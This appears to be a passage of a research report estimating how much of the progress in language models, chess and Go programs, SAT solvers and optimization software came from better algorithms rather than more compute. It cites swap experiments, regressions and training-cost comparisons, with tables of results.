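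Better training data could account for some of the missing factor. Beren Millidge, whose argument Epoch AI summarises, points out that training has moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, can be especially effective. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of BERT, the larger model it was trained on, with 3% of the training compute. Part of that saving appears only because the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

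Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the argument by taking a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text from each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. With the most compute, six years of better data gave a 12.0× gain and six years of better recipes gave 3.7×. On a log scale, data account for about two thirds of the total gain. If the two factors multiply, that total is about 44× in six years, or 1.9× a year.

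That experiment starts after the arrival of the transformer, so it leaves out the largest single invention. It also could not measure progress by loss, because a model's loss on any fixed text depends on how closely that text resembles the model's training data. Patel and Han instead used ten sets of fairly easy questions, and text that developers selected to teach facts and reasoning should help most on such questions. Data quality is therefore a better explanation for fast progress on benchmarks than for the falling perplexity that Ho and colleagues measured.

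In their formula, better use of data accounted for 19.3 of the 21.8 percentage points of algorithmic progress between the 2012 network and Gopher. This is weak support for the data argument, because Epoch AI reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to the parameters.

Some evidence also counts against a very large role for data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most public web collections were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although the researchers who made the comparison reported 10× for their own new collection. Some studies exclude distilled models and still find fast progress. However, by early 2026, models had improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale dependence. Epoch AI thinks better data explain it more easily.

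Training a model as good as GPT-2 now costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides this 600-fold saving, as a rough guess, into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software that uses the chips more fully, and 8× from better data.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Wikipedia perplexity is a poor guide to what current models can do, and most newer benchmarks saturate within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. In its formula, a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Two models with no benchmarks in common can be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each.

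They then assumed that capability equals k × ln(compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, which largely avoids Whitfill's problem. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

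The estimates differ across the three model families, however. LLaMA 2 gives 4× a year and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×, and the range is 1× to 50× once statistical error is included. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year in total, so on the central estimate better methods account for a little over half of this rise. Like the 2024 study, this one assumes that gains do not depend on scale.

An Epoch AI newsletter post from February 2026 gives an even higher best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The estimate covers all of training, including the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason, and counts better data as progress.

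Setting each rate against the same growth in compute makes the shares comparable. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1× a year for notable models, which gives these log shares:

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Log share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, recipes only | Question sets, 2019–2025 | 1.2× | 13% |
| Patel and Han, recipes and data | Question sets, 2019–2025 | 1.9× | 31% |
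| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, 2012–2023, extrapolated | 2.1× | 34% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Perplexity, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 56% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement, all stages of training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 62% (33% to 73%) |

Estimates of how much algorithms contributed rise as they include data, then the transformer, and then the later stages of training. Much of the disagreement is about which improvements to count.

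### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Until late 2026, outside researchers had to make such estimates from published models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's own data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, before any later training, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

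A faster fall in loss could come from better methods, more compute or both. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that public information explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI released a backlog of ordinary improvements all at once and then applied unused compute to them. The rate at which loss has fallen since February would then be weak evidence of how fast researchers are finding new methods. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to be certain of it.

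The measurements also have weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this and sees the record as further evidence that progress is speeding up.

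The flat part of the loss curve before 2026 matters as much for the split between compute and algorithms as the steep part after it. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining, chiefly reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, and Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out training after pretraining.

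Estimates based only on pretraining can miss large gains. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, so such an estimate would show almost no progress between them, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Dividing the 22-point difference between algorithms and compute would require figures for the compute used in reinforcement learning, and according to Epoch AI, developers have published too few to establish a trend.

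## How much of the progress in chess and Go programs came from faster computers?

Chess and Go programs use most of their compute while they play. A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, and picks the move that leads to the best result if the opponent plays well. On a faster computer, it can look further ahead. Better software evaluates positions more accurately or wastes less time on bad moves, so it can play equally well while examining fewer positions.

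A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64% in a long match, and one rated 200 points above should score about 76%.

### Sixty years of programs in one regression

Thompson and colleagues compared the strength of chess programs with the number of positions they examined per second, starting with a 1957 program that ran on an IBM mainframe. For Go, where early records are poor, they started in 1990 and measured compute in FLOP per second.

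| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31 | 104 |
| Elo gained per tenfold increase in compute | 242 | 246 |
| Variance explained (R²) | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Elo per tenfold increase, using only changes from one observation to the next | 93 | 209 |
| R² for those changes | 0.03 | 0.24 |

The last two rows come from a stricter test, in which Thompson and colleagues checked whether strength rose most when compute did, not just whether both rose over time. In Go it did, but in chess the relationship almost disappears and is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The test is demanding because programmers may need time to make full use of new hardware. Still, much of the R² of 0.88 clearly comes from the shared upward trend.

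Experiments support the figure of 242 points better than the 88%. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes tests from the 1970s in which Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against each other. For programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, looking one move further ahead added about 200 points and took roughly six times the speed, or about 257 points per tenfold increase in speed. Deep Blue's designers expected 200. Much later, in a test quoted in Uski's *SMP SF Formula*, the developers of Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, gave it eight times as much time in one-minute games. It gained 218 points, or 241 per tenfold increase.

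According to the regression, better software explains very little of the improvement in chess programs. The programs gained 37.6 points a year on average while their compute grew by 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, that growth accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points.

Grace objected to a similar calculation for 1978–1989, which attributed so much progress to hardware that it implied software had hardly improved. She thought this implausible because programs do improve on fixed hardware. For example, Rybka 1.1, the best chess program of 2006, was rated about 200 points below Rybka 4.1 on equivalent machines. Her own estimates are noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of progress in both chess and Go.

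Progress since 1997 also points to a larger role for software. That year, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it examined 200 million positions per second using 480 purpose-built chips. A good desktop processor of 2021 running Stockfish examined only about 78 million per second. Yet Stockfish 13 was rated about 3,550, while the forum author hippke puts Deep Blue at roughly 2,900. The ratings are not strictly comparable, and neither are the position counts, since each program does different work on each position. But programs that became some 600 points stronger without examining more positions must have gained mostly from software. Spending on chess computers peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, so a single regression from 1957 to 2019 averages over two different periods.

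### Old and new chess programs on equal hardware

Swap experiments, which test software from one period at the hardware speeds of another, measure the contribution of software more directly. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke slowed down Stockfish 8, a version without a neural network, to find out when a home computer could have beaten Kasparov. On hardware typical of 1997, Stockfish had a rating of about 3,000. On a 100 MHz processor from 1994, it matched Kasparov's rating of 2,850.

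*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* repeated the experiment and found a smaller contribution from software. This time hippke used measured speeds of Stockfish on old processors instead of general speed ratings, and found that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC. Ordinary PC programs reached that level around 2006, so the newer software was equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress.

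To estimate these ratings, hippke repeatedly halved the number of positions Stockfish 8 could examine. Here are the results for every second halving:

| Positions per move | Elo | Points lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 4.4 million | 3,268 | 34 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 63 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 175 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 228 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 363 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 536 |

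Extra compute adds far fewer points at the top of the table than at the bottom. A tenfold increase adds about 80 points over the top two steps and about 750 over the bottom two.

The table may exaggerate how much the gains shrink. Hippke played only about 100 games for each of the early halvings, so those results have a margin of error of tens of points. An eightfold increase at the top of his table adds 62 points, far less than the 218 that Stockfish's developers found, although their games may have used a different number of positions per move. The flattening also depends on the program. For Houdini 3, another chess program, it began at about 4 million positions per move instead of 1 million.

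In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke measured how much more compute Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. It needed 32 times as much. A good desktop processor from 2021 was about eight times as fast as one from 2013, so the faster processor could not make up for the older software.

Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points when given eight times the compute. hippke compared this gain with the rating gap between the two versions, which is 379 points on a list that includes many other programs. In Stockfish's own tests, where versions play only each other, the gap is 631 points. The gain is 50% of the smaller gap and 30% of the larger one, which gives his range of 30–50% for compute's share.

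However, both gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, so they measure only the gain from software. The total gain, from the old program on the old processor to the new program on the new one, is the gap plus the 189 points from hardware. Compute therefore accounts for 33% of the total (189 of 568 points) using the smaller gap and 23% using the larger one. Counting doublings instead of points gives a similar share, 38%, because hardware contributed three doublings (8×) and software five (32×). All of these figures come from games of 30 seconds or less, and hippke expected longer games to give similar results but did not test them.

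Informal matches between programs released further apart suggest even larger gains from software. *The future of computer chess*, a discussion that included Zhukov (2025), describes a match in which Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, lost badly to a 2020 version of Stockfish without a neural network, even though Fruit had 1,000 times as long to think.

In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* (2026), Kovaci ran a match between two chess programs, each on a single processor core. Houdini 6 had 15 minutes per game plus ten seconds per move, and Stockfish 18 had a hundredth of that. Stockfish won 41 games, drew 49 and lost 10, which corresponds to a lead of about 110 Elo points. With only 100 games, the true lead could be anywhere from about 65 to 160 points, but even at the low end, Houdini would need more than 100 times Stockfish's thinking time to keep up. The match is less useful as a comparison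 of independent programs because, according to a reply, Houdini 6 was itself derived from Stockfish.

### Better software and software for bigger computers

Giving an old program 1,000 times its usual compute is not entirely fair, because its programmers never designed it for that much. The two matches that Christiano proposed in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* would deal with this problem. The first, at the old program's level of play, measures the gain from better software alone. The second, at the new program's level, also includes the benefit of adapting software to bigger computers. Dividing the second gain by the first gives the size of that benefit, a factor of 100 in his invented example.

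Christiano suggested using the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship as the old program and a recent Stockfish as the new one. The new program could use only as much memory as the old machine had. The first match would probably understate what programmers could achieve, because few people still try to write strong programs for very slow computers.

The Stockfish 8 and Stockfish 3 experiments resemble the first and second matches respectively, but use different pairs of programs. In his 2020 experiment, hippke also kept memory constant, which may be unrealistic for the oldest machines. One of his results does show a program adapted to modern hardware. Leela Chess Zero, which is built around a large neural network, can beat traditional programs on modern hardware, but at the speed of a 1990s PC it needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of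 3,000.

Chess programmers disagree about how much of the software progress would still help on old machines. In the discussion that Zhukov joined, Christopher Whittington argues that most of it depends on fast processors and large memories. Stockfish, for example, collects information about a position in the first milliseconds of its search and uses it to guide the rest. Another participant proposes that an improvement may really be hardware progress if it does not fit in the memory of a chess computer from the early 1990s, which had 64 kilobytes for the program and 8 for its working data.

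Zhukov's example, the chess program ice4, suggests that strong software can be small. It takes up only 4,096 bytes but has a rating of 3,151. However, it earned that rating on modern computers, so the rating does not show how well ice4 would play with the speed and working memory of an old one.

### Training compute hidden in the software

Swap experiments have another problem, which became much larger in 2020. Stockfish 12, released that year, was the first official version to evaluate positions with a neural network instead of rules written by people. The network is small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor.

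Stockfish's developers trained the first network to predict the score the old evaluation function would give after a search several moves deeper. *Chess AI* (2021) therefore calls the network a "search depth multiplier". The computer does some of the searching during training, and the finished program benefits in every game.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) shows how much this can save. Stockfish 15.1 could use either kind of evaluation, so the researchers changed that one component and adjusted the number of positions until each version played as well as Leela Chess Zero did with 400 positions per move:

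| Program | Positions per move for equal strength |
|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero, with a large neural network | 400 |
| Stockfish 15.1, with its small neural network | 81,000 |
| Stockfish 15.1, with hand-written evaluation | 4,100,000 |

The small network cuts the number of positions about 50-fold. *Chess AI* reports that each position takes about twice as long to evaluate, so the saving in run-time compute is closer to 25-fold. Leela examines far fewer positions than either version of Stockfish but does much more computation on each one.

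In a swap experiment, this entire saving counts as software progress, because the experiment measures only the compute used during play. But producing the network takes a lot of compute too. The Stockfish team says its new training system can train networks on more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela, whose own network learned from a huge number of games against itself. Someone who installs Stockfish 18 on an old computer gets the results of all that computation without having to repeat it, and Stockfish 18 had the same advantage over Houdini in Kovaci's match.

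Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that would have taken more compute to produce than the old program's developers had access to. The experiment with Stockfish 8 largely meets this condition because that version has no neural network, but the comparison between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 doesn't, because Stockfish 13 has one.

By a rough calculation, compute's share of the progress between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 would rise from 33% to 56% if the whole improvement from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12 were credited to compute instead of software. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) puts that improvement at about 130 points. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) attributes about 80 points to the network, and moving only those to compute would raise its share to 47%. Both adjustments are probably too large, because someone also had to invent a network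 that runs fast enough on an ordinary processor.

Older forms of precomputed knowledge matter much less. Endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left, can take up enormous storage space. In tests reported in *Useful data*, tables for up to six pieces added about 20 points in ten-second games and 11 in one-minute games.

With enough training, a program can play well with hardly any search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that one of Leela's networks, choosing moves without search, reached ratings above 2,600 in fast games on the website Lichess. That is well below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Zhukov quotes an estimate that Stockfish 17.1 would be stronger than the best humans at around 100 positions per second, while Deep Blue examined two million times as many. A PC from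 the 1980s might be able to examine 100 positions per second, but it would not have enough memory for Stockfish's neural network.

Developers also use compute to test their ideas. Stockfish's volunteers lend their computers to a shared platform, Fishtest, which plays many games to check whether a proposed change helps. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) found that the number of tests per day grew by 23% a year, while Stockfish's software efficiency grew by 55% a year, with a sudden jump when developers added the neural network. The data suggest that more testing led to faster progress, but the cause could also run the other way, if volunteers contribute more when the project looks promising.

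### Better search and neural networks in Go

Go is harder for computers than chess. After each player has moved once, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Rules for judging who is ahead are also harder to write in Go, and for decades Go programs were much weaker than good amateurs.

The first big advance was Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006. The program plays many quick simulated games from the current position to the end. It judges moves by who wins these games instead of by a hand-written evaluation, and it focuses later simulations on the moves that have done well so far. Programs soon reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small board.

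The method also gave programmers a good reason to use bigger computers, since more simulations make the program stronger. In 2008, the developers of MoGo, one of the leading programs, ran it on supercomputers. Grace describes an experiment from the same year in which MoGo with 64 simulations per move was about as strong as FatMan, a weaker program from the same period, with 1,024, or 16 times as many. Doubling the number of simulations added roughly 100 points to either program, with smaller gains as the number grew.

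The next advance combined this kind of search with neural networks that pick out promising moves and evaluate positions. DeepMind's AlphaGo used both when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its hardware included 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors (GPUs). Thompson and colleagues estimate that it had at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

These two advances may help explain why compute accounts for only 49% of the variance in Go, compared with 88% in chess. Programs with similar hardware could differ enormously in strength, depending on whether they used the new methods. However, the other 51% doesn't measure how much algorithms contributed. Go programs' compute almost doubled each year, which adds about 71 points a year at 246 points per tenfold increase. By this calculation, compute would account for about 85% of the average 84 points a year they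 have gained since the 1970s.

As in chess, it is hard to say whether neural networks in Go programs count as better software or as a benefit of better hardware. A reader of Christiano's post points out that KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with just one simulation per move. Older programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. The reader still gives most of the credit to hardware, arguing that the search methods are old and only modern machines made it practical to train the networks.

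### KataGo's savings in training

KataGo provides better evidence about algorithms, because its developer measured training compute directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned Go entirely by playing against itself, but its main training run used as much compute as one TPU, Google's specialised AI chip, provides in about 41 years. Facebook's version, ELF OpenGo, took about 74 GPU-years. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo passed ELF OpenGo after 1.4 GPU-years on the same type of GPU, about a fiftieth of the compute. In three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo on a single GPU, KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games.

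One of the improvements addresses a conflict between playing many training games and searching carefully for each move. A program needs many finished games to learn which positions are winning, because each game has only one result. It also needs careful searches to learn which moves are good, but these slow the games down. KataGo searched carefully on only a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, so it played many more games with the same compute while still learning from the careful searches.

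Wu tested six groups of changes by removing one at a time from shorter training runs of about two days:

| Change | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| Careful search on only some moves | 1.37× |
| More exploration of unlikely moves, without teaching the network to prefer them | 1.25× |
| Network layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | 1.30× |
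| Predicting the final score and who will own each part of the board | 1.65× |
| Extra information about Go, and small shortcuts | 1.55× |

The six changes multiply to about 9.1×. The first four, which could apply to many other problems, contribute a factor of about 3.6, and the last two, which are specific to Go, contribute about 2.6. Wu thinks the true total is higher, because several of the changes were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference from the older programs to their infrastructure and implementation.

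Training budgets soon grew again despite this saving. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that KataGo needed 513 GPU-days to pass ELF OpenGo, but that later, stronger versions trained for more than 15,000. Even these versions used less compute than ELF OpenGo, which trained for 74 GPU-years, or about 27,000 GPU-days.

The regression for Go captures none of this because it measures operations per second, not how long a program trained. Compute savings in one game also may not carry over to another. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) follows KataGo most closely, but warns that the best way to divide compute between playing more games and searching more carefully may differ in chess.

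## How much did algorithms contribute in SAT solving, optimization and other classical problems?

SAT solvers and optimization programs use their compute at run time, like traditional chess programs. The solvers researchers have compared across decades contain no pretrained neural network, so new software run on an old computer does not benefit from hidden training compute. Success is also easy to define, because a solver either finds a correct answer within the time limit or fails.

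### What a SAT solver does

SAT is short for satisfiability. A SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. The solver must find values that meet every condition, or prove that there are none. Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Bob and Cara:

- Ann or Bob must come.
- Ann and Bob cannot both come.
- If Bob comes, Cara must come too.

Inviting only Ann meets all three conditions. With three guests there are just eight combinations to check, but with 300 there are about 10⁹⁰.

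In the early 1990s, most solvers that could also prove that a problem has no solution used a method called DPLL. A DPLL solver gives one variable a trial value, works out what follows, and goes back to try the other value if it reaches a contradiction. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) took over in the late 1990s. When a CDCL solver reaches a contradiction, it works out which earlier choices caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination in the rest of the search.

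### Old and new SAT solvers on old and new machines

For their swap experiment, Fichte and colleagues picked three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019. The old machine had a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one had a Xeon from 2019 that ran at up to 3 GHz. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per problem. The 200 test problems came from solver competitions held in 2009 and 2012.

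| Solver | Year | Problems solved on the 1999 machine | Problems solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| Siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers solved an average of 94 problems on the old machine, while the old solvers averaged 80 on the new machine. By this measure, software contributed slightly more than hardware. But the two groups tie at 124 if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved.

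Shapley values turn these results into shares. Here is the calculation for two pairs of solvers:

| | Siege to MapleSat19 | Grasp to Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain, from old solver and machine to new | 158 (37 to 195) | 115 (73 to 188) |
| Gain from the solver if it comes first | 40 (37 to 77) | 33 (73 to 106) |
| Gain from the solver if it comes second | 102 (93 to 195) | 112 (76 to 188) |
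| Average of the two | 71 | 72.5 |
| Algorithmic share | 45% | 63% |

These are the lowest and highest shares among the nine pairs. The share is 55% using each group's average, and exactly 50% using the problems that at least one member solved.

The averages don't show how much of the gain requires both a better solver and a faster machine. Replacing Grasp with Glucose on the old machine adds 33 problems, and moving Grasp to the new machine adds only 3. Doing both adds 115, so the other 79 require both changes. For Siege and MapleSat19, 62 of the 158 added problems require both. The algorithmic share therefore depends on the order of upgrades, ranging from 29% to 97% for Grasp and Glucose and from 25% to 65% for Siege and MapleSat19.

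The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote his own versions of several generations of solver in the same programming style, so they differ mainly in method. Comparing them shows where the joint gain from hardware and algorithms comes from. His DPLL solver keeps exploring the same dead ends, so a faster computer helps it little. Fichte and colleagues found that it solved 6 problems on an old machine and 4 on one twenty years newer, while his CDCL solver went from 31 to 98.

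The benefit of better software can also depend on the hardware. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new machine but was the weakest of the three modern solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues could not firmly explain this, but suspected that its data structures and settings suited modern hardware. Some of its advantage may therefore be what Christiano called adaptation to bigger computers.

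The algorithmic share also depends on which old solvers are used. Satz, from 1998, solved only 7 problems on the old machine and 9 on the new one. Comparing it with Glucose would raise the algorithmic share to 77%. Fichte and colleagues left such weak solvers out of the old group, so their results measure progress since the best early CDCL solvers and exclude most of the gain from inventing CDCL.

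Other choices affected the result in both directions. The tests used one processor core per solver and the same memory limit, so the comparison didn't count hardware gains from parallel processing or larger memories. The tests also left out recent competition problems that were too big for the old machine. But developers had often used this set of 200 problems to tune their solvers, which may have helped the newer ones.

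Over shorter periods, SAT solvers have improved more on hard problems than on easy ones. Grace compared the best solving times in the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, which ran on fairly similar hardware. On 189 practical or handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions, the time fell by an average of 19% a year. It fell by 9% a year for problems that had first taken less than a second and by 24% a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds.

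### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is the problem of finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. Suppose a workshop has 24 hours of work and 6 sheets of plywood to make desks and bookcases. A desk takes 6 hours and 1 sheet, and earns $500. A bookcase takes 4 hours and 2 sheets, and earns $400.

If it could sell fractions of furniture, the best plan would be 3 desks and 1.5 bookcases, for $2,100. A linear programming solver can find this plan easily. But rounding down to 3 desks and 1 bookcase earns only $1,900, and rounding up to 2 bookcases takes 26 hours, which is too long. The best whole-number plan is 4 desks and no bookcases, which earns $2,000.

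A mixed-integer solver starts with the fractional plan and splits the problem into two cases, one with at most 1 bookcase and one with at least 2. Even a fractional plan with at least 2 bookcases can earn no more than $1,800, so the solver can skip that case once it has found the $2,000 plan. Real problems may need an enormous number of splits, so ruling out more plans early can save a great deal of time.

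The optimization researcher Robert Bixby measured progress in CPLEX, a commercial solver. According to Grace, he ran the versions released from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 practical problems, apparently all on the same hardware. The solver's speed roughly doubled each year. Bixby selected the problems from a library of 2,791 by removing duplicates, many that were too easy, and a few that were too hard.

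A longer estimate comes from Mazumder and Radchenko (2016), in *The Discrete Dantzig Selector*, a statistics paper that relies on these solvers. They report that mixed-integer software became 780,000 times as fast between 1991 and 2015, independently of the machine, while hardware became about 570,000 times as fast between 1993 and 2015. Multiplied together, the two make a 450-billion-fold gain. They credit the software's progress to several techniques, including:

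- cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional plans but no whole-number ones
- simplifying a problem before the search starts
- better rules of thumb for finding good plans early
- faster linear programming, which the solver uses at every step.

Grace reports comparable figures for linear programming, again from Bixby, and for simulations of spin systems, which are simplified models of magnets. These pairs of multipliers give the following log shares:

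| Problem | Period | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware | Log share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | Up to 2004 | 3,300× | 1,600× | 52% |
| Mixed-integer programming | 1991–2015 (hardware from 1993) | 780,000× | 570,000× | 51% |
| Spin-system simulation | 1970–1995 | 10,000,000× | 1,000× | 70% |

Adjusting for the different starting years barely changes the mixed-integer result. Software and hardware each improved by about 1.8× a year, which gives algorithms a share of 48%.

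The hardware figure is a bigger problem, because a 570,000-fold gain in 22 years means doubling every 14 months, much faster than Moore's law. The gain probably reflects larger machines as well as better chips, and a company that solved its planning problems on an ordinary computer would have seen less improvement. If hardware had improved only in line with Moore's law, it would have gained about 2,000-fold, and the algorithmic share would be 64%.

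The rate of progress also varied over time. Linear programming algorithms improved little between 2004 and 2011, according to Bixby's figures, so a study of those years would give algorithms a much smaller share. The spin-system figures come from a report that argued for funding large-scale simulation, and Grace suspects that its examples were chosen for their fast progress.

### Problems that old solvers could never finish

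To calculate how much faster a new solver is than an old one, experimenters need both to finish the same problem. If the old solver would run for centuries, they have to leave that problem out or record the time limit in place of the true time. Both choices make the measured speedup smaller than the real one.

Better algorithms and hardware have together made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times as fast as they were in the early 2000s. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) takes this range from earlier analyses, including one by Koch and colleagues (2022). It also reports that solvers now find proven best answers, or nearly best ones, in seconds or minutes for problems that were out of reach a few decades ago. No single technique explains the change, and solvers are still improving, partly by using graphics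 processors for linear programming.

The SAT experiment avoids the difficulty by counting solved problems instead of comparing times, but the count can't exceed the 200 problems in the test. MapleSat19 solved 195 of them on the new machine, so even a much faster solver could have solved only five more.

AI models can now solve some problems that remain open after years of work with conventional solvers. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-6.2 Astra took 11 to 34 minutes to prove the best answers to three open problems from MIPLIB, a standard collection of mixed-integer problems. One proof took 20 minutes and concerned a solution from 2019 that had taken 11 hours of conventional processing to find. These times exclude the compute used to train the model, so they are not comparable with a conventional solver's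 times. Stockfish's neural network complicates the chess results for the same reason.

### Factoring large numbers

Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a number, such as 3 and 5 for 15. It is easy for small numbers but very hard for large ones, and some forms of encryption depend on that difficulty. Grace found that the largest number anyone had factored grew from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits by the early 2010s, or about 5.5 digits a year.

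Grace could not determine how much of the progress in factoring records came from hardware. Record attempts had no time limit, and the compute they used grew about 10,000-fold after 1990, partly because people were willing to run more computers for longer. Separating the contributions of hardware and algorithms would require knowing how large a number an old method could have factored with the new amount of compute. Nobody had measured this with a swap experiment, and Grace found no good estimate of how the required compute should grow with each extra digit.

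### A survey of 113 kinds of algorithm

In 2010, scientific advisers to the US president wrote that in many areas, gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Their evidence came from linear programming alone. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) examined how typical this was, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. It grouped algorithms into 113 families, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list.

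One way to measure progress in algorithms is to compare how the number of steps grows with n, the size of the input. An example is the problem of finding which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took a number of steps proportional to n³. Improvements reduced this to n², then n log n, and by 1982 to n. Going from n³ to n cuts the steps by a factor of a million for a list of 1,000 numbers, and by a factor of a trillion for a list of a million numbers.

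Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems. Some may already have had the best possible algorithm, and others may have attracted little research. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because researchers found a replacement whose number of steps grew as a fixed power of the problem size instead of exponentially.

Sherry and Thompson compared 110 of the families with the average yearly improvement in processor speed from 1978 to 2017:

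| Size of problem (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% a year |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% a year |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% a year |

For the median algorithm family, algorithmic improvements outpaced hardware improvements only when the problem size n was above roughly a trillion. Linear programming is therefore unusual, and for most textbook problems of moderate size, users gained more from faster machines than from better algorithms. Algorithmic progress was also less steady than hardware progress, as families averaged only 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm. In the 1970s, 34% of families improved, and the share was lower in later decades.

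The better algorithms in this survey are scale-dependent innovations, like the transformer, because their gains grow with the problem size, n. Faster computers make bigger problems practical, which makes existing algorithms more valuable.

These results are consistent with the solver studies because they measure something different. Sherry and Thompson counted only reductions in the worst case, the number of steps needed on the hardest input of a given size. They also treated a change from one exponential-time method to another as no improvement. DPLL and CDCL both take exponential time on the hardest inputs, so replacing DPLL with CDCL would not count as an improvement, even though it made many practical SAT problems solvable. The survey also excluded approximate methods and software that spreads the same work over several processors.

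### Better bounds that do not speed up practice

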